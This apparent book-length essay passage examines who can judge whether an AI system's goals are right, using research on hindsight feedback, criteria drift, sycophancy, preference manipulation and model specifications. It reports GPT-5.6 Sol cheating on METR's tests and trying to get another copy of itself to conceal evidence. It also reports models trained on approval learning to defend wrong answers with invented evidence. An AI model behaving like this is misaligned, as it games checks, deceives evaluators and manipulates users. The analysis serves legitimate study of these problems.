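Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the assistants apart. Their early ratings correlated significantly with how well the customers did for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. This is strong evidence that feedback before the outcome can mislead when the assistant knows the facts and the customer doesn't. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a language model supplied all the feedback used in training.

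The method relies on a simulator, which Liang and colleagues argue can be inaccurate as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said. The assistant then gains nothing by making things sound better than they are, since its words can't change the simulated outcome. When they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own smaller model, the average value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

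The argument covers errors that the assistant might cause in the simulator's predictions, but not errors the simulator makes anyway. If the simulator wrongly predicted that cheap laptops have long-lasting batteries, an assistant could earn good ratings by recommending cheap laptops, without exaggerating. The marketplace left little room for such errors, because the outcome was whether a product met one requirement, which could be looked up in a table. In the study of routes for the elf, a simulator that treated dry grass as slippery would have shown falls that would never happen, and evaluators would have continued to steer her away from safe edges.

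Hindsight also has to extend far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping the simulation after *N* steps is at most γ^(*N*+1) times the largest possible difference in return, where γ is the discount factor. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, this limit is about 73% of that difference for a 30-day simulation and 16% for a 180-day one. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory would have needed about six months of hindsight and a simulator that accurately modeled the bottle market. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple form of simulation may fail for processes with many stages, and they leave more adaptive forms to future work.

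### A passed test and a fair pass

Software tests also show only part of what happened. They record whether a program produced the expected output, but the operator has to look at the run to learn how. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much this can matter.

METR reports a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source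 code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

| How METR counts a run with detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

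An operator who saw only the test results would get the estimate in the last row, which is at least 24 times as high as that of a judge who inspected the runs and rejected the cheating. Even inspection doesn't produce a definite answer. A run that METR counts as a failure might have succeeded if the model had worked honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. If METR missed any cheating, those runs still count as successes, which would make the figure too high. Leaving out the affected runs makes the interval very wide, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

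METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The people at Thule had likewise judged the radar's warning by what they knew from other sources.

METR could classify the runs partly because it had access to the model's unedited reasoning. It found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, METR argues, it would probably also have caught something worse. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

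By the same argument, a future model with a cleaner record would be harder to assess, because it might have stopped cheating or training might have made it better at avoiding detection. METR considers the second explanation plausible because the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and METR itself saw the model reason about its test environment. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

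## When the system's output changes the operator's judgement

Real operators change their minds about what they want as they read a system's output. The assistance game and the model by Lang and colleagues both assume that what the operator wants stays fixed while the system works, even if the operator is wrong about other things, such as what a clean log shows. Some operators find out what they want by seeing results, and judge better afterwards. Others come to approve of something only because of how the system presents it. A log of ratings can look the same in both cases.

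### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied how people decide what counts as a good answer from a language model. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and looks for automatic checks that agree with the grades. Nine people who use language models professionally tried it on 100 outputs from a model asked to list the entities, such as brands, in a set of tweets.

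Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that listed an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After more grading, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to rethink what the rule about hashtags meant after noticing that some outputs kept the hashtag from a tweet ("#Nike") while others gave only the name ("Nike").

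Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria before they can grade, but they work out the criteria by grading, so they cannot write a complete list in advance. Teachers similarly revise a marking scheme after reading the first essays. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs and another model would produce different outputs. That is plausible, but the sessions were short and did not test it.

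If they are right, a designer who writes a specification before seeing any output lacks something an operator learns by watching. Knox and colleagues allowed for this when they accepted changes to a reward function after an agent's behaviour had led the designer to reconsider what the task should measure. But the two participants who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have learned either that the rule was stricter than they needed or only that this model would not meet it. Researchers could test this by showing them a model that lists only proper nouns. If they then wanted the strict rule back, they had lowered their standard to suit the first model.

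Drift also makes the grades less useful as data. One participant twice gave an output a failing grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. A program that treats all the grades as reflecting one standard will fit a mixture of the old and new standards.

### Confident wording and wrong answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied the tone of the answers that people judged, whereas nobody had designed the outputs in *Who Validates the Validators?* to win over the graders. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to use an authoritative and persuasive tone and another to use a cautious and uncertain one. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and for each type of error the researchers checked 300 answers themselves.

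The crowdworkers underestimated how many answers had factual errors, most of all when the tone was assertive. They reported factual errors more often in cautious answers than in answers with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found them less often. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with scores for overall quality, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that this does not show which causes which, because good answers may simply sound more assertive. Their own checks are better evidence, though they concede these were not strictly unbiased.

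In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a reward that imitates human approval, and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, evaluators saw a long passage, a question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

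| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements by evaluators, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, users' preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

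After the training, the models answered hardly any more questions correctly than before, and the evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in its accuracy cannot explain the rise. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to argue consistently for false claims.

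The evaluators in the reading task had the full passage on their screens but little time to read it, so the results apply to hurried judges. People with no time limit had supplied the correct answers. The programming result is less direct evidence about approval, because its reward came from two simple tests that stood in for human evaluators. In a pilot, human evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

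### How people rate agreement

Researchers call a language model sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 people read about a dilemma in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds.

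In both experiments, people who got the affirming AI rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. With the written dilemma, they considered the writer more in the right by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, and with their own conflict, they considered themselves more in the right by about 1 point. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. A later version in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single interaction was enough to make people less willing to do so. The ratings are a poor check on the advice, because the advice had already changed how participants saw the conflict.

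In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. An "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two versions had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions.

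On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower for respect than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47). They also rated it lower than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). In a separate test, a simulated user pressed each version to accept wrong answers. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

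The policy questions had no correct answer, so the people discussing them were not choosing falsehoods. Naveed and Fain also cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the model's tone. In their other study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

More flattery does not always raise users' ratings of an AI. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and either sycophantic one. The ordinary version was already agreeable. On one set of two-choice questions, it picked the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which used 30 decision tasks, likewise found that a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT was sycophantic on average, as 84.7%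 of 249 surveyed experts had predicted. Naveed and Fain's result is compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose affirming AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. In both sets of experiments, people gave lower ratings to an AI that agreed less than ordinary models do.

People may choose an AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A program that learned only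 from their choices could not determine whether people picked an AI because they felt understood or because its advice was useful.

Operators may also fail to notice that an AI is agreeing with them too much. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more and a less sycophantic chatbot as helpers in problem-solving and found that users largely missed the effect of sycophancy on the answers. One user thought the way they had phrased their requests might be why the chatbot "just validated my ideas". When the less sycophantic chatbot corrected another user's mistaken theory, the user ignored the correction, did not make the suggested fixes, and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because they still believed it was wrong.

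### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened and why the company did not catch it.

OpenAI trains the model on a weighted mixture of reward signals for such things as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that users' feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and it had some evidence that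 memory can make sycophancy worse.

Before the launch, the company had several kinds of evidence:

- Its standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

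OpenAI sided with the users and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI should have given the users' approval less weight. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the update had learned from the same kind of clicks. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not it has improved. The expert testers' unease was vaguer, but they knew the company's written description of how its models should behave. That document already discouraged sycophancy, so the intended goal was right in this respect, and the fault was in the rewards used to represent it.

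OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems of this kind even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and because several changes were released together, it does not establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the problem.

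### Whose verdict counts

Long-term satisfaction is a better guide only if the person is a better judge later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health if that were easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

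Their model changes one assumption of ordinary reinforcement learning. The value of an action depends on θ, which stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at the time, and the system's actions can change θ.

In their main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob values each showing at -100, and the converted Bob values it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to both and that the system runs for three days. If it shows him the material every day, the original Bob would value the three days at -300 and the converted Bob at +300, although the system has done exactly the same things. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing between such verdicts:

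| Rule | Whose verdict counts | What the system should do if Bob starts with his original outlook | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's on each day, as he is that day | Show the material (-100 + 100 + 100 = 100) | It can pay to change him |
| Final reward | Bob's as he is at the end | Show the material (300) | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Bob's as he is at the start | Nothing | His starting views stay in charge, good or bad |
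| Natural shifts | Bob's as he would have been without the system | Nothing | The system cannot help him improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's on each day, but the system must not alter how he develops | Nothing | It may rule out almost any useful action |
| Myopic reward | Bob's on each day, with no thought for later days | Nothing | Influence that pays off at once is still allowed |
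| Privileged reward | That of one version of Bob whom somebody selects | It depends on the selection | Somebody has to decide which Bob is right |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible Bob's, and all must like the policy at least as much as inaction | Nothing | Often only inaction qualifies |

Most of these rules leave Bob alone, but some do so only because of his initial preferences. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, then under the initial-reward rule the system should keep showing him conspiracy material, and convert him back if he recovers by chance. Following the same rule can even push people away from the preferences it protects. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. Judged by his initial wishes, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, however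 miserable he becomes.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. Under the real-time rule, *n* days of conspiracy theories give a total reward of −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is above 0 from the third day. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause an irreversible change in a person if the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it. A system that plans only one step ahead would not show Bob conspiracy theories, but it would show clickbait to a user who enjoys it now and trusts the recommendations less afterwards.

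Developers apply something like these rules even without having heard of them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained on clicks resembles the real-time rule, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training language models on human feedback resembles the final-reward rule, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. The delayed ratings that Liang and colleagues proposed also rely on the later self's judgement. Delay helps when someone buys a television, because the customer can then see whether it has the promised resolution, but in Bob's case it would only guarantee that he gives the rating after he has been converted.

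### Learning or manipulation

Most people would say that the system manipulates Bob and that EvalGen's users learned something, but it is hard to tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone. Suppose the system offers piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. Bob would value each lesson at -100 if he never took up the piano, but he values each at +100 once he has begun, and he loses interest if the lessons stop. All eight rules give the same answer as before, yet many people would now want the system to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

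They define a system as influencing a person if the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing. This definition covers good teaching as well as deceit. It is also hard for operators to apply to themselves. Cheng and colleagues could detect a change because they randomly assigned people to two kinds of AI and compared the groups. An operator who has used one system for a year can't observe how their own judgement would have developed with another.

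It is easier to tell whether a system has taught or misled an operator when the answer can be checked. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more answers even though the answers were barely more likely to be correct, so the models had misled them rather than taught them. There is no answer key for questions such as whether a four-day week should be standard or how strict a rule about proper nouns should be.

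An operator also has more reason to distrust a change of mind if the system could earn reward in training by causing it. GPT-4o's update rewarded approval directly, whereas nobody had trained the model in the tweet task to loosen its graders' criteria. This is only grounds for suspicion, because a tutor whose pay depends on pupils' ratings may still teach them well.

Regret is also an unreliable test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. It suggests that people would regret some of these interactions, but acknowledges that the ratings may reflect a lasting desire to defer to someone else. Regret also depends on the later self's judgement, so if Bob has been successfully converted, he won't regret it.

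One objection is that no neutral standpoint exists from which to tell learning from manipulation. Bob's earlier self, his later self and any outsider all judge by their own values. A Bob who had never encountered the system would not be neutral either, because his family, his newspapers and other companies' software would still have shaped him. Carroll and colleagues largely accept this objection. They doubt that anyone can define a single best policy for a person whose preferences change, and they regard the choice between the rules as a moral one.

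The objection is weaker for mistakes of fact, because the truth does not depend on which version of a person is asked. It also allows influence that every version of the person would accept, though Carroll and colleagues find that this condition rarely lets the system do much. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes count. The comparison is only partly reassuring because, unlike a friend, a system can be adjusted after every conversation to win more approval in the next one.

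## Who has the knowledge needed to judge

A company that writes rules for a language model sets the same goal specification for all the model's users. The company knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail. Users know what they want from it, and often nobody else does. The model also affects people who wrote neither the rules nor the requests. Each group has some claim to judge whether the rules are right, for reasons that also apply to other kinds of goal.

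### Who writes the rules for a language model

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Anyone at the company can propose changes, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves each update. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company revised the document because models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values in situations that their instructions don't address.

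Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its model Claude a constitution, and announced a new one in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). According to *Claude's Constitution*, many people inside and outside the company contributed to the text, as did several Claude models. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude and tries to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution does not fully fit some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses.

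OpenAI writes its rules mainly for people, so that they can inspect and debate them, while Anthropic writes mainly for Claude and puts precision ahead of accessibility. A user can't know from reading either company's rules how its model will behave, because both companies admit that their models do not always follow them.

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it. The "developers" in this scheme are businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models, so they are closer to operators than to designers.

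| Kind of rule | Example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | Only a decision by OpenAI |
| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | An explicit instruction from a developer or user |
| Guideline | Tone and style | An explicit instruction, or hints in the context |

The model should usually mock a user who asks for it, because the request has more authority than the default against abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, as OpenAI describes it, the company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

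### Local knowledge and the operator

The best-known argument for leaving a decision to the people on the spot comes from economics. In 1945, Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner cannot run an economy well because much of the necessary knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, but telling a planning office would not help, because the opportunity would be gone before the office had added the information to its statistics.

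The same reasoning supports having the operator judge whether a goal is correct. A goal is correct only if it leads to what the operator wants in the operator's own circumstances. The operator knows those wants and circumstances but cannot pass all of that knowledge on, so a designer would have to judge the goal without some of it.

OpenAI relied on this argument when it removed most of its detailed style rules in October. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company reasoned that the right style depends on each user's language, culture and individual preferences, and that the user's comments and context are the evidence of those preferences.

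OpenAI also argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. This argument is about who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if OpenAI understood a user's interests better than the user did.

An operator may know what they want without knowing what the goal leads to, which is the weak point in the argument from knowledge. The operator who mixed up the two switches wanted the right thing but would have refused every reward function that reliably produced it. Hayek's shipper is in a better position because he knows both the ships and his own interests.

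A defender of the operator can reply that the operator should judge results and leave the means to the system, as a shipper's customer does without inspecting the engine. This works where the operator can see the result and reacts to what they really care about. It failed with the GPT-4o update, which learned from users' approval and began to flatter them. To guard against a repetition, OpenAI's rules now allow a model to infer a preferred tone from hints, but not to drop its objectivity based on a prediction of what the user would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of users who have said they are committed Democrats and ask about a US Supreme Court decision. The model should give them the arguments of both sides unless they explicitly request a partisan view. In effect, OpenAI accepts a deliberate instruction, but not the model's prediction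 of what would please a person, as evidence of what that person wants.

OpenAI also decides which questions to leave to users. It cut back its rules on style, along with sections that told models to love humanity and be curious. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. If he is right, the company has mistaken a question of values for one of taste, and users who adjust the model's tone will never notice the mistake.

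### What only the designer knows

By the behavioural standard, a goal is correct if it leads a particular system to behave acceptably. If judging a goal means predicting what the system will do with it, the designer is a better judge than the user. The designer knows how the system learns, sees its failures across many users, and can run thousands of tests, while a user has only a handful of conversations.

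Some of OpenAI's reasons for writing detailed rules support this. Its rules advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems. Later models learned to do this in training. A user who got a wrong answer from an earlier model could have complained about it, but probably wouldn't have guessed that the order of the steps mattered. OpenAI adds that real use includes many rare cases that appear only at scale. A user who meets one can't tell whether it is a one-off or part of a pattern.

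But the designer's knowledge is also limited. OpenAI says that nobody can fit all of a model's behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. The people who checked the GPT-4o update missed its problems, even though they knew far more about the model than its users did.

The company's tests cannot make up for this entirely. Together with its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI released a set of scenarios that covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, a small part of which comes from judging the older models by rules written after them. Like the proofs that Smith discussed, these tests do not compare the text with the world. If a rule is wrong, the model that follows it most faithfully gets the best score. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the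 rules, OpenAI corrects either the behaviour or the rules, but a failed test doesn't determine which needs correcting.

Another worry is that a designer with the final say can serve its own interests. An earlier version of the Model Spec moved all the rules into the chain of command, including some that had previously stood above it. thezvi pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever held the top level could then change the other levels.

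OpenAI's answer is to publish its rules. It promises never to use its own instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose, and says it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue or for time users spend without benefit. It argues that published rules restrain whoever changes them, because any change has to be explicit. This reasonably addresses the fear that OpenAI will quietly change the text. It helps less if OpenAI openly makes a change that users dislike, or if training departs from the text in ways that few people could detect.

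### A goal as an incomplete contract

One compromise is to let the designer judge how the system behaves and the operator judge whether they want that behaviour. This will still miss some situations that neither of them thinks of in advance.

Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what each party must do in every circumstance that might arise. Nearly every contract is incomplete, since people can't foresee all the circumstances and would find it too expensive to write them all down. Legal scholars add that contracts work anyway because law and custom supply terms that the parties never wrote. Suppose a removal firm agrees to carry boxes to a van by the shortest route, and a vase stands in the way. The workers walk round the vase, though no clause mentions it, because they know what any customer would expect and that a court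 would blame them if they broke it.

A goal for an AI system has similar gaps. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, compares AI designers to contracting parties and legislators, none of whom can write an "if-then" rule for every case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025 version, since replaced) mentions a user who asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and finds that it has deleted all the files, which the request did not rule out.

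The argument against relying on either the designer or the operator is that neither can write a complete goal, so the system will sometimes have to fill a gap. Whether it does so properly depends on shared norms, such as the understanding that tidying does not include destroying things. The designer and the operator did not invent these norms and could not list them. Judging the goal therefore requires drawing on culture and law as well as on what the two of them know.

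The user needs no theory of contracts to see that deleting the files was wrong, but sees this only after the files are gone. To prevent the mistake, something has to supply the missing term before the system acts.

Nay suggests borrowing lawyers' methods for dealing with gaps. A rule such as "do not drive above 50 km/h" is easy to apply but covers only what its author thought of. A standard such as "drive with reasonable care" applies on ice, in fog and beside a school, as long as drivers and judges share an understanding of reasonable care. People build up that understanding case by case. Nay's main example is fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone like a trustee to act in another person's interests, which no list of permitted acts could replace.

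OpenAI makes a related comparison with a written constitution, which needs court rulings to settle cases its drafters did not anticipate. The current Model Spec contains several examples of gaps and how to fill them. In one that Clubic describes, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. Read literally, the instruction permits the model to invent a death in the family. OpenAI wants the model to admit it has failed and ask whether the user will pay.

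In other cases, a user has written a term that the system must not reinterpret. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose a budget of up to $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It may not exceed those limits afterwards, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. The model may use a norm to fill a gap in the agreement, but not to override its terms.

thezvi complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so teach little about hard cases. The flight is a good illustration. The lie would be wrong by almost anyone's standards, so the example does not show whose standards count when they differ. A harder version would have the airline waive the fee for anyone with an "urgent family matter" and the user hurrying home to a child's school play.

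### Whether the system shares the norms

The contract argument relies on something the removal workers have and a robot may lack, which is a lifetime of experience among people who care about vases. The proposals for applying contract theory to AI treat this as a research problem, asking how to build systems that connect an incomplete instruction with the norms around it, as people do. Somebody then has to judge whether a system makes that connection correctly, which is the original question applied to a different specification.

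The objection is less serious for language models than it was for robots with hand-written rewards. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. A model that can explain why people walk around a vase evidently has access to the norm.

A model that has the relevant knowledge may still not act on it. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used methods that the tasks had expressly forbidden, so the problem there was not an unwritten term. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Institutions also govern people and firms partly by punishing them. A removal firm that breaks vases loses customers and lawsuits, but it is unclear what would have the same effect on a model.

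Norms also conflict with each other. OpenAI gives this as a reason for having written rules, because people disagree on the value judgements behind what counts as "helpful and safe", and a more intelligent model would not remove that disagreement. A system can learn from culture and law that it should not fake a bereavement, but it can learn much less from them about how blunt to be about a friend's business plan.

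### Disagreement as a way to find gaps

Nobody can list the gaps in a set of rules in advance, but people can look for them indirectly. OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic request and another can tell whether it follows the rules. If readers who know the rules keep disagreeing about an answer, the rules probably have a gap.

In 2025, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* applied this idea with language models as the readers. The researchers generated scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored the values each response expressed and found more than 70,000 scenarios in which the scores diverged significantly. They report that high divergence strongly predicts problems in the rules, such as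 ambiguous wording and principles that contradict each other.

For example, rules about warmth and honesty can conflict. Suppose a user reads out a dull speech for a sister's wedding and asks whether it is good. One rule favours encouragement and another forbids lying. If the specification doesn't cover how the two rules relate, one model might praise the speech and another might criticise it, and a rule would support either response. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this conflict by requiring the model to follow ordinary politeness but not tell white lies.

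The method needs no answer key, so it can find an unclear rule even if nobody yet knows what the rule should be. For the same reason, it cannot identify a rule that is clear but wrong. If every model interprets a bad rule the same way, the scores agree and the method does not flag the scenario. Models that learned from similar text may also share a misreading. And because the four companies train their models differently, some of the divergence may come from training rather than from a flaw in any company's rules. Divergence is therefore most useful for showing people which passages to reread.

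### Operators who are wrong about their own values

The arguments so far take the operator's wants as given. But people want things they later regret, and some of those wants were mistaken even by their own standards at the time. If a correct goal is what the operator would want after thinking it through with better information, the operator's approval today is only provisional evidence that the goal is correct.

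OpenAI accepts part of this. As thezvi describes the current rules, a model should check with a person if it expects that they wouldn't endorse their request on reflection. In one example in Clubic, someone has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later demands a chocolate fondant. The model should ask a simple question, then place the order if the person confirms. If they order cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask anything.

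This is close to the case of Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant follows the later request but makes sure she remembers her earlier instruction. Alice had asked for more than a reminder, so she might reasonably think the model had let her down. OpenAI's reason is that a system that secretly decides what people want deep down is paternalistic, and that a model must never treat its prediction of a person's decision as the decision itself.

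A more ambitious approach would have the system work out what a person would want after reflection and pursue that. It might first learn the conditions the person wants to live in while they settle what they value, such as safety, time to think and people to talk to. It would then predict the lives that would follow and learn the person's full set of values from those predictions.

Any such method needs a rule about which of a person's acts and statements are mistakes, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the acts alone don't reveal this. The two-stage method assumes that anything a person does may be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their life to go. This rule is more plausible than most, but it is probably still false. Someone may ask for complete freedom from persuasion only because they can't tell good persuasion from bad. If they could, they might gladly let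 a wise adviser argue with them, and a system that treated their request as infallible would deprive them of that advice.

A defender can answer that the rule need not be exactly right, because a system that gets a person's values slightly wrong may still produce a very good result. How much this helps depends on how hard the system optimises for what it has learned.

A deeper problem is that the word "mistake" implies a standard that the person has failed to meet, and there may be no such standard. Suppose a woman reads a powerful argument that she should give most of her money to strangers, and she does so. If she had first read an equally powerful argument for putting her family before everyone else, the argument for giving might not have persuaded her. The values she reaches on reflection depend on the order in which she read the arguments, and neither order is obviously a mistake. If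 such cases are common, there may be no fact about what she would want on reflection in general, because it would depend on the particular reflections she went through.

One could reply that the correct goal exists in principle and could be found by ranking every course of action open to the operator, but whoever does the ranking must make the same judgements she is unsure about. A more modest reply is that the order in which she hears arguments may matter less than the example suggests. The things a person holds most important might survive most sequences of arguments, as long as nobody chooses the sequence to steer that person toward a particular view. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, and the need for that condition is a further reason to worry about systems that gain from changing their users' minds.

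The argument from reflection therefore justifies asking the person a question, but seldom justifies overruling their answer. It is strongest when the person has already stated the standard, as with the customer who wanted help with sweets. When a system would have to supply the standard itself, it has no more access to the person's considered values than the person has.

### People who neither design nor operate the system

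In another example that Clubic reports, a user asks ChatGPT to write a birthday invitation for a friend, Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. The model should suggest ramen and minigolf and not mention his sobriety. Leo has a good deal at stake, but he gave no instructions and will never rate the conversation. He may not know that his friend told the model about him.

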